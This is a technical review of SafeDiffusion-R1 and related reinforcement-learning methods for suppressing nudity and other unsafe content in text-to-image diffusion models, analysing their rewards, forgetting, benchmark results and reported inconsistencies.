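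*ShieldDiff* (2024) used reinforcement learning to reduce nudity in generated images, fine-tuning a diffusion model with a reward that combined a CLIP score with a nudity score. The main novelty in SafeDiffusion-R1 (2026) is a reward that needs no nudity detector.

### The steering reward

The reward uses HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences. HPSv2 turns a picture and a text into unit vectors, $z_I$ and $z_T$, whose dot product $z_I \cdot z_T$ is high when the picture fits the text. On unsafe prompts, rewarding this score would train the generator to draw the unsafe content the prompts describe. Kumar and colleagues therefore shift the text vector before comparing it with the picture vector.

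They compute the direction of the shift once, before training, from two lists of short phrases called anchors. The five safe anchors include "appropriate image" and "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and the three unsafe ones include "pornographic material". With $\bar z_{\text{safe}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}$ as the average vectors of the two lists, the safe direction is

$$v = \frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}} - \bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert \bar z_{\text{safe}} - \bar z_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert}.$$

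A prompt counts as unsafe if $z_T \cdot v$ is negative. The reward for a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$ is then

$$r(x,c) = \begin{cases} z_I \cdot \dfrac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v \rVert} & \text{if } z_T \cdot v < 0, \\[2ex] z_I \cdot z_T & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

SafeDiffusion-R1 sets the steering strength $\alpha$ to 0.5, a value chosen by comparing nudity rates on validation prompts. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce safer images from unsafe prompts.

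With GRPO, the formula becomes simpler. All the pictures in a group share a prompt and therefore a denominator, and dividing every reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\delta$. For an unsafe prompt, training in effect scores the pictures by

$$z_I \cdot z_T + \alpha\, z_I \cdot v,$$

which is the match with the original prompt plus half of the picture's score along the safe direction. The following example uses invented numbers for a prompt that asks for a nude on a sofa:

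| Picture | Match with the prompt | Score along the safe direction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude on a sofa | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Clothed figure on a sofa | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Grey blur | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.065 |

The clothed figure scores highest because it gains more along the safe direction than it loses in prompt match. If $\alpha$ were below one third, the nude would score highest. The blur is as safe as the clothed figure but scores far lower because it shows nothing described in the prompt. The steering reward therefore gives the model an incentive to keep following prompts, whether or not training is online.

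The paper's pseudocode differs from this formula by shifting the text vector for every prompt, including harmless ones. A picture generated for "a red bench" would then also score higher if it looked like a wholesome photo, which could change the generator's style on ordinary requests.

### Prompts, adapters and limits on each update

Kumar and colleagues had the chatbot Grok write the unsafe training prompts, which are about 1,900 descriptions of nude men and women. The harmless prompts, more than 7,100 in the style of GenEval, ask for things like a certain number of objects or one object beside another. One experiment instead used more than 30,000 safety prompts from the AlignGuard project.

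Training changes only rank-4 LoRA adapters in the attention layers of the denoising network. These adapters have about 2.4 million weights, less than 0.3 percent of the network's 860 million. Using small adapters can by itself limit forgetting. In AlignGuard, whose main version also uses rank 4, picture quality fell steadily as the rank increased.

A full run has 300 epochs and about 300,000 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. It takes about 72 GPU-hours, or nine hours on the team's eight AMD GPUs, while the UCE edit takes less than a minute.

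The main experiments use groups of 16 pictures per prompt, and the ablations, which test parts of the method separately, use groups of four. If a prompt gives a safe picture one time in ten, a group of 16 has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one, compared with 34 percent for a group of four. The ablations therefore have fewer safe pictures to learn from on difficult prompts.

Several settings keep each update small. The clipping range is 0.0001, advantages are limited to between −5 and 5, and gradients are capped at a norm of 1. There is also a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, but its descriptions conflict. In the main text, it limits the distance from the previous iteration. In the appendix, it measures the distance from a "reference policy", and the pseudocode for the update has no KL term.

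Kumar and colleagues estimate the divergence as

$$\hat D = (\rho - 1) - \log \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the current model's probability to an older model's, and report that it stayed below 0.05. They take this as confirmation that the model did not drift. But their own definition of $\rho$ uses the model that drew the current batch as the older model. On that definition, the estimate covers only the last few updates and does not measure the distance from Stable Diffusion v1.4. If the older model is the original one, 0.05 nats at each of the 40 trained steps could add up to 2 nats for a whole picture. The idea that online training stays close to the base model therefore remains untested here.

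### Results from two different models

Kumar and colleagues report most of their results for two models. The main model uses both safe and unsafe anchors. The unsafe-anchor variant replaces the safe phrases with a single full stop, so its reward favours pictures unlike the unsafe phrases. The table shows both models' results on the 4,703 I2P prompts. The nudity counts come from NudeNet, a body-part detector, and the results for the other categories come from Q16, a classifier of inappropriate pictures.

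| Measure on I2P | Base model | Main model | Unsafe-anchor variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Inappropriate pictures, overall (%) | 48.9 | 18.07 | 33.43 |
| Sexual (%) | 60.2 | 11.60 | 27.18 |
| Shocking (%) | 59.5 | 14.60 | 26.17 |
| Self-harm (%) | 47.9 | 15.86 | 36.83 |
| Violence (%) | 46.3 | 17.33 | 32.01 |
| Hate (%) | 44.2 | 16.02 | 30.74 |
| Illegal activity (%) | 40.0 | 26.00 | 40.44 |
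| Harassment (%) | 37.5 | 25.12 | 39.56 |

The abstract combines the variant's 15 detections with the main model's 18.07 percent, as if one model had achieved both. Kumar and colleagues separate the two counts on their project page, but in the model card for the released weights they again credit both figures to a single model, trained with 25 safe and 20 unsafe anchors. That conflicts with the paper's appendix, where the main experiments use five safe and three unsafe anchors.

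Most of the difference between the main model's 31 detections and the variant's 15 comes from feet, bellies and armpits, which NudeNet also counts. These make up 27 of the main model's detections and 12 of the variant's. Detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 304 in the base model to four in the main model and three in the variant. The offline method AdvUnlearn left two, and RECE left 18.

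Small differences between methods also mean little because the counts vary from study to study. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 646 detections here, 796 in Gandikota and colleagues' work on ESD, and 743 in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* by Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026). But that last paper and Kumar's report identical totals for several rival methods, such as 182 for UCE and 424 for Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method. Both teams probably copied those totals from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods.

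### Harms absent from the training prompts

All the unsafe training prompts were about nudity, yet the main model also generated fewer violent, hateful and shocking images. Kumar and colleagues call this generalization to new kinds of harm. However, two of the five safe anchors are "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", so the reward also covered violence.

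The unsafe-anchor variant lacked those phrases and improved much less, with rates for harassment and illegal activity slightly above the base model's. Some of the apparent generalization may therefore come from the wording of the anchors. A nudity count alone is also a poor measure of safety. NudeNet found only 15 body parts in all the variant's pictures, but Q16 still classified 27 percent of the variant's pictures for sexual prompts as inappropriate.

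Other tests suggest that the safety training is fairly robust. Kumar and colleagues tried nine samplers, including some that add no noise after the start, and unsafe scores were close to zero with all nine by the end of training. They also report that adversarial prompts from the MMA-Diffusion set succeeded 2.6 percent of the time against the released model with five safe and three unsafe anchors, compared with 22.6 percent against the base model.

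SafeDiffusion-R1's online method does not clearly remove more unsafe content than AlignGuard. Liu and colleagues report that AlignGuard cut the share of inappropriate pictures on I2P by 69 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 66 percent (from 35 to 12 percent) for version 2.1. SafeDiffusion-R1 cut it by 63 percent. The base rates differ, so the two teams did not measure in exactly the same way, and AlignGuard had training pairs for all seven categories. Still, these figures do not support the claim that fixed data are too static to suppress unsafe content.

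### GenEval with and without matching prompts

The claim that SafeDiffusion-R1 avoids forgetting depends mainly on GenEval. Kumar and colleagues drew four pictures for each of its 553 prompts and report these shares of correct pictures, in percent:

| Task | Base model | RECE | Trained on nudity prompts only | Trained on nudity and GenEval-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.81 | 94.69 | 96.88 | 99.06 |
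| Two objects | 39.65 | 27.02 | 43.94 | 61.36 |
| Counting | 31.56 | 29.69 | 35.00 | 30.00 |
| Colours | 74.73 | 71.01 | 78.19 | 76.33 |
| Position | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.75 |
| Matching colours to objects | 5.75 | 3.75 | 6.75 | 10.50 |
| Overall | 42.08 | 38.36 | 44.12 | 47.83 |

The headline gain, from 42.08 to 47.83 percent, comes from the model trained on GenEval-style prompts. Prompts with two objects account for about 3.6 of the 5.75 points. Because this model was trained on the skills that GenEval tests, the improvement counts towards $\Delta_g$ and is not evidence that the model kept abilities it wasn't trained on.

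The model trained only on nudity prompts is more informative, because it was not trained on GenEval's tasks. It scored 44.12 percent, two points above the base model. If the 2,212 pictures were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about one point, so the gain could be partly or wholly due to chance, but a large loss is unlikely. This is the best evidence for the no-forgetting claim, at least for short prompts about everyday objects.

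RECE, the only offline method in the comparison that changes the model's weights, lost nearly four points, mostly on prompts with two objects. The comparison omits AlignGuard, which the paper calls Safe-DPO, although AlignGuard's training pairs and adapters would make it the closest offline alternative.

Kumar and colleagues also plot the HPSv2 score during training as a sign of quality, but the reward uses HPSv2, so this score is not an independent check.

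### A worse FID on everyday scenes

On 3,000 COCO captions, the main model's FID rose 40 percent, from 37.35 to 52.28. The next table lists Kumar and colleagues' results on this test, along with I2P nudity counts where they report them. CLIP-T is the CLIP score without the usual multiplication by 100.

| Method | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 646 | 37.35 | 0.313 |
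| UCE | 182 | 37.41 | 0.311 |
| SPM | – | 38.05 | 0.312 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 424 | 38.10 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 121 (ESD-u) or 312 (ESD-x) | 40.73 | 0.303 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe-anchor variant | 15 | 48.50 | 0.312 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main model | 31 | 52.28 | 0.311 |
| SalUn | – | 70.96 | 0.282 |
| Scissorhands | – | 172.88 | 0.223 |
| EraseDiff | – | 307.70 | 0.179 |

The results for earlier methods range from almost no change with UCE to ruined pictures with EraseDiff, and SafeDiffusion-R1 falls in the middle. On this test, training online did not give better retention than training offline. SafeDiffusion-R1 did remove far more nudity than UCE, so some of its rise in FID could come from the greater removal. The FID results omit the methods that came closest to it on nudity (SAeUron, AdvUnlearn, CPE and RECE), so retention cannot be compared at equal safety.

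Kumar and colleagues attribute the higher FID mainly to training on synthetic samples, which differ from COCO's photographs. They read it as a shift in distribution that need not mean worse pictures. The pictures may be no worse, since Lee and Pak showed that FID can rise without any forgetting. A shift towards the polished pictures that HPSv2 scores highly would also explain why CLIP-T hardly moved and GenEval improved.

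But synthetic samples are a weak explanation for the shift. According to the paper, training on the model's own samples should reduce the mismatch between data and model, and so preserve the model's abilities. GRPO also changes the weights only when rewards differ within a group, so the samples alone cannot cause the shift. It has to come from what the reward favours. Both versions of SafeDiffusion-R1 trained on their own samples, but their different anchors led to FIDs of 48.50 and 52.28, which fits this explanation.

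Kumar and colleagues also argue that some rivals get a low FID by losing variety, smoothing textures or producing pictures that resemble COCO. They support this with example pictures but do not measure variety. The argument is unconvincing for UCE, because UCE's FID is only 0.06 above the base model's, and Lee and Pak found that FID on COCO worsens when variety falls.

Prompting the main model for plain, unpolished snapshots would be one way to check whether it lost an ability or only changed its default style.

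### Losses that FID and CLIP can miss

A nearly unchanged CLIP score is weak evidence of retention. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) that safety-trained generators can keep good FID and CLIP scores while losing details of the prompt. They use TIFA, in which a vision model answers questions about whether the picture shows what the prompt requested. A method called DES lost 6.2 percent on TIFA, while their own method, SAGE, lost 1.2 percent.

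They trace such losses to text encoders whose vectors for different prompts become too similar. SafeDiffusion-R1 does not change the text encoder, so it should avoid this problem, but Kumar's team did not run TIFA or a similar test to check. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports only a small loss for AlignGuard on such a test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, another sign that offline training need not do much damage.

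The reward might also narrow the range of people in the pictures. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, finds that CLIP-based rewards vary with people's apparent demographic group. Both DPO and GRPO can amplify this bias. HPSv2 is a CLIP-based reward, so it may have this bias. Neither GenEval nor CLIP-T would detect a narrower range of people.

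### Online runs that ruined the generator

The reward ablations are the clearest evidence that online training can cause severe forgetting. Kumar and colleagues compared their steering reward with several alternatives. The SafeCLIP rewards favour pictures that match harmless prompts and penalize those that match unsafe ones. One version subtracts a fixed amount when LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, judges that a picture matches an unsafe description. The last alternative is the CLIP score multiplied by −1, with unsafe prompts only.

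| Reward | Harmless prompts | Mean unsafe score | FID | CLIP-T (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| SafeCLIP | 100,000 | 0.816 | 93.27 | 28.23 |
| SafeCLIP | 2,000 | 0.700 | 91.84 | 28.41 |
| SafeCLIP | 7,000 | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| SafeCLIP with LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| CLIP score times −1 | none | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
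| Steering reward | 7,000 | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The purely negative reward removed nearly all unsafe content, but FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49. Even for harmless prompts, the generator produced blurred pictures with unnatural colours and little structure. In the invented sofa example, this reward gives the nude −0.30, the clothed figure −0.26 and the blur −0.05, so the blur scores highest. This is reward over-optimization, in which the score rises as the pictures become useless. Fresh samples do not prevent it, because each new batch can contain pictures that match the prompt even less and so score higher.

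The run with the negative reward also had no harmless prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage each caused. The steering reward did well on GenEval even without harmless prompts, which suggests that the negative reward was the main problem.

The ablations are also relevant to the main model's higher FID. With every reward, the generator trained on its own samples, yet FID ranged from 91.84 to 167.49. The smallest increase, less than one point, came with a reward that left most of the unsafe content in place. FID here depended on the reward, the prompts, and how much unsafe content training had removed.

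A second failure came when Kumar and colleagues tried a larger, more varied set of safe anchors written with ChatGPT. GenEval fell to 10.8 percent, about a quarter of the base model's score. They describe this as a collapse in utility under overly strict anchors but do not analyse it further. One possible cause is that many phrases in the longer list describe a particular kind of picture, such as a peaceful landscape or a cute animal. A reward that favours landscapes would lower the score for a prompt that asks for two benches.

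The model card for the released weights makes this result harder to interpret. In it, Kumar and colleagues report 47.83 percent on GenEval for the model with 25 safe and 20 unsafe anchors, which seems to be the design that scored 10.8 in the paper. Either the two anchor sets differ or one of the descriptions is wrong.

Training on the AlignGuard prompts gave the best balance of safety and quality in the paper, with 48.8 percent on GenEval and a nudity rate of 0.5 percent. The best and worst of these runs used the same training method. Online sampling alone therefore does not protect a generator if its reward pushes it in a harmful direction, just as on-policy distillation did not protect language models from a harmful teacher.

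### Errors in the comparison with offline methods

The paper's overview of methods labels DDPO as offline, but Vysotskyi and colleagues use it as the standard on-policy baseline. Any forgetting with DDPO would therefore be evidence against online training. The overview also lists a 2024 paper by Clark and colleagues as DPO, although that paper's method follows the gradient of a reward through images the current model generates. So at least two of the methods labelled offline train on samples from the current model.

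The paper also criticizes offline methods for their fixed supervision. In SafeDiffusion-R1, the pictures change during training, but the anchors, the safe direction and HPSv2 stay fixed. HPSv2 was trained on a stored set of human choices. In the model card, Kumar and colleagues even present the fixed target as an advantage.

The results for AlignGuard contain an arithmetic error. Its overall rate of inappropriate images is listed as 19.82 percent, but the five categories with figures range from 20.7 to 33.33 percent and average 27.87. The other two, hate and shocking content, have no figures, and a plain average of all seven could be 19.82 only if their rates added up to less than zero. They may have been counted as zeros, since dividing the sum of the five by seven gives 19.91. The error favours AlignGuard, because a rate of 27.87 percent would put it well behind SafeDiffusion-R1's 18.07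 instead of close to it. AlignGuard's nudity count of 425 comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, whereas the base count of 646 beside it comes from version 1.4.

### The missing offline run

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of online sampling, because SafeDiffusion-R1 differs from UCE, ESD and AlignGuard in its prompts, its reward or target, and the weights it trains, as well as in the source of its images. Any of these differences could raise or lower its score.

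The missing experiment would be fairly simple. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 would generate 16 images for each of the same 9,000 prompts, and the same steering reward would score them. Researchers could then train the same rank-4 adapters on the stored images, using SFT on the highest-scoring ones or DPO on pairs of high and low scorers, with the same KL penalty where the method allows it. Plotting nudity against GenEval and FID at several checkpoints would show which method preserves more of the model's general ability at equal safety. An intermediate version that generates new images only once per epoch would show how recent the training images must be.

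A useful comparison would also include harmless prompts close to the target, such as requests for swimmers, classical statues and medical drawings. COCO and GenEval contain few of these. Several training runs per method would also help, since the reported scores have no error bars.

### Releases and related work

SafeDiffusion-R1 is still a preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The team has published three sets of weights and a data set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so replication is possible. Anyone attempting it would first need to find out which base model the weights come from, because their download page lists Stable Diffusion v1.5 while the paper describes training v1.4.

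Vysotskyi and colleagues used online reinforcement learning to reduce nudity with a different method and reward, and without any training on abilities the model should keep. Their training also removed most of the nudity, cutting detections from 743 to 40. They do not claim that on-policy training prevents forgetting, and they warn that the model could retain its abilities less well on prompts unlike those they tested.

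A later method avoids changing the generator at all. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small separate network that watches a picture take shape. Every few denoising steps, it chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1 and corrects the predicted noise:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} - \kappa\, a\, d,$$

where $d$ is the part of the prediction that the prompt shares with an unsafe concept and $\kappa$ sets the maximum correction. With $a = 0$, the generator draws exactly what it would have drawn anyway. The reward penalizes strong corrections and any departure from the base model's path, a more direct restraint than SafeDiffusion-R1's KL penalty if that penalty compares only successive versions.

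The generator cannot forget because its weights stay frozen, but needless corrections from the extra network could still spoil harmless pictures. The protection is also easier to remove than protection trained into the weights, since anyone with a copy of the generator can run the generator without the extra network.

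## Other tests of online reinforcement learning on image generators

SafeDiffusion-R1 combines online sampling with other components, so its results don't show the effect of online sampling alone. Experiments that trained image generators for other goals, such as drawing the right number of objects, come closer to isolating that effect. They also suggest that the KL penalty protects image generators more than it protected most of the language models.

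### The same reward, online and offline

SafeDiffusion-R1 lacks an offline run, and the closest substitute is in an early study, *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). *DPOK* trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with supervised training and with reinforcement learning, using the same reward, ImageReward, for both. It trained a separate model for each of four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". For supervised training, the base model generated 20,000 images in advance, and images with a higher reward counted for more. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained generated 20,000 images during training. Both methods changed only LoRA adapters.

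The online method, DPOK, maximizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(z_0,c)\right] - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\,\|\,p_0(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\big)\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the base model. The sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two models' finished pictures, because ignoring the half-finished arrays cannot increase a divergence. Keeping the sum small therefore keeps the finished pictures close to the base model's.

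The supervised method also has a penalty. At each noise level, it minimizes a multiple of

$$r\,\lVert z_0 - f_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f_0(z_t,t,c) - f_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the trained network's estimate of the finished picture and $f_0$ the base network's. The first term copies high-reward pictures, and the second holds the model near its base on those same stored pictures.

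Reinforcement learning and supervised training both raised ImageReward, but reinforcement learning raised it more on all four prompts. Supervised training gave lower aesthetic scores than reinforcement learning, in some cases lower than the base model's, and often produced over-saturated colours. Eight human raters preferred the pictures from reinforcement learning, both for quality and for how well they matched the prompt.

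Fan and colleagues then removed the penalties for the rabbit prompt. Without its penalty, the online model drew unnatural shapes and over-saturated colours, so fresh samples alone did not protect it. With the penalty, it scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The supervised model's penalty improved the look of its pictures but lowered its ImageReward score, and none of the four strengths they tried gave high scores on both. Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to the offline penalty covering only the stored pictures, while the online penalty covers whatever the model currently draws. Preference training in DUO had the same weakness until its developers added a separate preservation loss.

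This is better evidence than any of the safety experiments for the second premise, that damage comes from data the current model did not produce. The reward was the same, and the stored pictures came from the base model. But reinforcement learning can make a picture with a negative reward less likely, whereas the supervised method never gives a picture a negative weight. The models also rank in opposite orders under the two penalties.

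More importantly, the study hardly tests forgetting. The scores come from 50 pictures per model, all drawn for the prompt that the model had trained on, and a good picture of a green rabbit is little evidence that the model can still draw buses or beaches. Fan and colleagues also trained online on many prompts at once. With 104 COCO captions, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43, but they again tested the model on its training prompts and had no supervised model for comparison.

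### How fresh the pictures need to be

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO, which generates 256 pictures and then makes four updates in each round. They compared it with reward-weighted regression, which generates 10,000 pictures per round and trains on them, weighting each by an exponential of its reward. DDPO earned higher rewards on all three tasks, which were to produce pictures with small file sizes, pictures with large file sizes, and attractive pictures.

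To test whether fresher data explained this, Black and colleagues ran reward-weighted regression with smaller batches, drawn more often. The results improved up to a point and then got worse, and the method did not match DDPO at any setting. The number of updates per round stayed the same, so fresher data also meant more training per image.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, compared more methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. (This is a different team from the one behind AlignGuard.) That generator is a flow model, which predicts a velocity $v$ and follows it from noise to picture along a path with no randomness after the start. GRPO needs random choices to reinforce, so Flow-GRPO replaces the path $dx = v\,dt$ with

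$$dx = \left[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x + (1-t)\,v\big)\right]dt + \sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is random noise. The added term in the brackets offsets the spreading that the noise causes, so in theory the distribution of pictures stays the same at every noise level. DanceGRPO, another method from 2025, adapts GRPO to both diffusion and flow models and also covers video.

The Flow-GRPO team compared its method with SFT and DPO, drawing a group of pictures for each prompt. SFT trained on the best picture in each group, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The offline versions always drew pictures from the base model, while the online versions switched to a newer copy of the model every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward and online DPO the second highest, ahead of offline DPO. The team plotted only the reward that each method trained on, so the comparison shows that pictures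 from newer copies of the model help it learn, but does not measure what it forgets.

Sampling from the current model can also compound errors, because a bad update can spoil the next batch of training data, which cannot happen with a fixed data set. Stable Diffusion mixes two noise predictions, one made with the prompt and one without. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, the first round of reward-weighted training went well, but later rounds quickly deteriorated. They suspect that each update upset the balance between the two predictions and so made the next round's training pictures worse. Training on the mixed prediction solved the problem.

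### Training without the KL penalty

The Flow-GRPO experiments include a comparison at equal gain, which is rare in research on image generators. The team trained the model with and without a KL penalty for each of three goals: GenEval's object tasks, legible lettering, and a high PickScore, which predicts human preferences. They then measured quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. In the table, a higher DeQA score means fewer visible flaws, such as distortion and damaged texture.

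| Training goal | KL penalty | Score on the goal | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 95% (from 63%) | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | no | 93% (from 59%) | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | yes | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 (from 21.72) | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
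| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Both GenEval models trained on their own recent pictures and reached 95 percent. DeQA fell by 1.30 points without the penalty and by 0.06 with it. On-policy sampling alone therefore did not preserve quality here, whereas removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of the language-model runs.

This result fits poorly with the idea that on-policy training finds the nearest way to succeed. The two models succeeded equally often, but the one trained without a penalty made much worse pictures on other prompts. The reward may be part of the reason, since GenEval's checks don't penalize a gradual loss of sharpness.

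The PickScore model without a penalty did well on all the quality scores in the table, but its pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. The team shows this loss of variety with example pictures but doesn't measure it. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) also takes up the problem. A safety-trained generator could have the same fault and still score well on GenEval and CLIP.

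Training for GenEval with the penalty did little harm to related skills. On T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relationships differ substantially from GenEval's, the trained model improved in six of seven categories. Its texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the penalty does more than stopping early would. Black and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it may not. They trained without a penalty and picked, by eye, the last version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate. On the four DPOK prompts, their model beat DPOK's published scores after the same number of pictures, so a short run does not always need a penalty. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO with a suitable penalty needed longer training, but it matched the reward of the run without one and kept its picture quality, so for that model, at least, the penalty was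 not equivalent to stopping early.

Later work on flow models also relies on the KL penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) credits it with reducing catastrophic forgetting and reward hacking, and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) credits it with preserving general capabilities. The second paper also notes that when training is strictly on-policy, $\rho$ is always 1, so GRPO's clipping has no effect and only the KL penalty constrains the model.

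### Rewards that favour bad pictures

Black and colleagues report two cases of reward over-optimization. When they rewarded pictures that compress poorly, the generator eventually produced only noise. In another run, LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture of eight turtles included the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA read as six.

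The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^* \propto \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the base model draws one garbled picture for every million good ones, and that the reward model mistakenly gives the garbled picture 1.0 and the good ones 0.8. The odds of a garbled picture become

$$10^{-6} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, about one picture in 18,000 is garbled. With $\beta = 0.01$, garbled pictures outnumber the rest 485 to 1. The penalty protects the generator only if it is strong enough to offset the error in the reward, and developers rarely know the size of that error in advance.

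On-policy sampling does not prevent a model from learning to produce garbled pictures that score well. A picture that turns up once in a million draws will probably never appear in a batch, but slightly garbled pictures will. If they score a little higher than the rest, training makes them more common, and the next batch contains some that are more garbled. This probably happened with SafeDiffusion-R1's reversed CLIP reward.

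Milder changes can spread too. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and nearly all its pictures became more like cartoons, although the reward was not designed to encourage that. They suggest that the base model's training data may have shown such scenes mostly as illustrations, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. In a separate run, training for attractive pictures of 45 kinds of animal also raised the aesthetic scores of pictures of other animals and, to a lesser extent, of everyday objects such as toasters. Training on unsafe prompts is therefore likely to cause some change of style on harmless ones.

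### One reward after another

*Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* tests training on one reward after another. In one series of runs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained first for aesthetic quality, then for HPSv2 and then for small file size. The current model generated the training images throughout, but the method backpropagated each reward's gradient through the last denoising step instead of using a policy gradient.

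The paper compares this plain method with RID, which adds a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's recent weights. RID penalizes the difference between the teacher's picture and the model's at the last denoising step.

| After training on | Method | Aesthetic | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | 5.23 | 25.77 | 71.54 |
| Aesthetic | plain | 6.07 | 22.74 | 85.53 |
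| Aesthetic | RID | 6.03 | 25.76 | 79.40 |
| then HPSv2 | plain | 5.79 | 23.19 | 89.71 |
| then HPSv2 | RID | 5.94 | 25.46 | 80.04 |
| then file size | plain | 4.98 | 22.39 | 104.85 |
| then file size | RID | 5.55 | 25.00 | 80.28 |

Training on just one reward lowered the plain method's CLIP score by three points. By the end, its aesthetic score was below the base model's, so it had lost the first skill it learned as well as some general quality. Part of that loss comes from a conflict between goals, because rewarding small files favours simple pictures. Averaged over all six orders of the three rewards, FID rose to 130.92 with the plain method and to 85.95 with RID.

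The two methods had nearly the same aesthetic score after training on the first reward, so RID did not protect the model merely by teaching it less. RID's teacher changes along with the student, so a restraint that changes during training can evidently help. The reference model in SafeDiffusion-R1's KL penalty may also change in this way.

A developer who trains a generator first against nudity and then against violence would face a similar problem. The results suggest rechecking the earlier goals and general quality after training on each new goal.

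### When safe pictures are rare

Online training can only reinforce pictures that the generator draws. Suppose that 1 percent of the pictures for a prompt are safe and that the reward is 1 for a safe picture and 0 for an unsafe one. A group of 16 independent pictures contains at least one safe picture with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.149.$$

In the other 85 percent of groups, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward. On average, the generator must draw about seven groups, or 108 pictures, to get a useful one. That group has a strong effect. If exactly one of its 16 pictures is safe, that picture has an advantage of 3.87, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26.

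The chance of getting at least one safe picture depends on the size of the group:

| Safe share of pictures | Group of 4 | Group of 16 | Group of 24 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 21% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 6.2% |

Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24, compared with 16 in SafeDiffusion-R1's main experiments. Larger groups take proportionally more compute to generate. The true chances may also be lower for SafeDiffusion-R1, because all the pictures in a group start from the same noise. If that noise tends to produce a nude, the whole group may be unsafe.

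More randomness during denoising makes the pictures in a group differ more. In Flow-GRPO's lettering task, rewards rose slowly with little added noise and faster with a moderate amount. Too much noise ruined the pictures, so they all scored zero and training failed.

A graded reward helps more directly, because it can rank pictures that all fail. For counting, Flow-GRPO uses

$$r = 1 - \frac{|n - n^*|}{n^*},$$

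where $n^*$ is the number of objects requested and $n$ the number drawn. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, two earn 0.5 and three earn 0.75, so the model can improve before it ever draws four. A safety reward could likewise score a partly clothed figure above a nude. SafeDiffusion-R1's steering reward is graded too, so nearly every group gives some signal.

That signal may have little to do with safety. If 16 pictures are equally unsafe but differ slightly in lighting, a graded reward will still rank them, and GRPO will give them full-sized advantages. A pass-or-fail reward would give no signal for such a group. Graded rewards make learning possible on difficult prompts, but they also give the generator more ways to earn reward without becoming safer.

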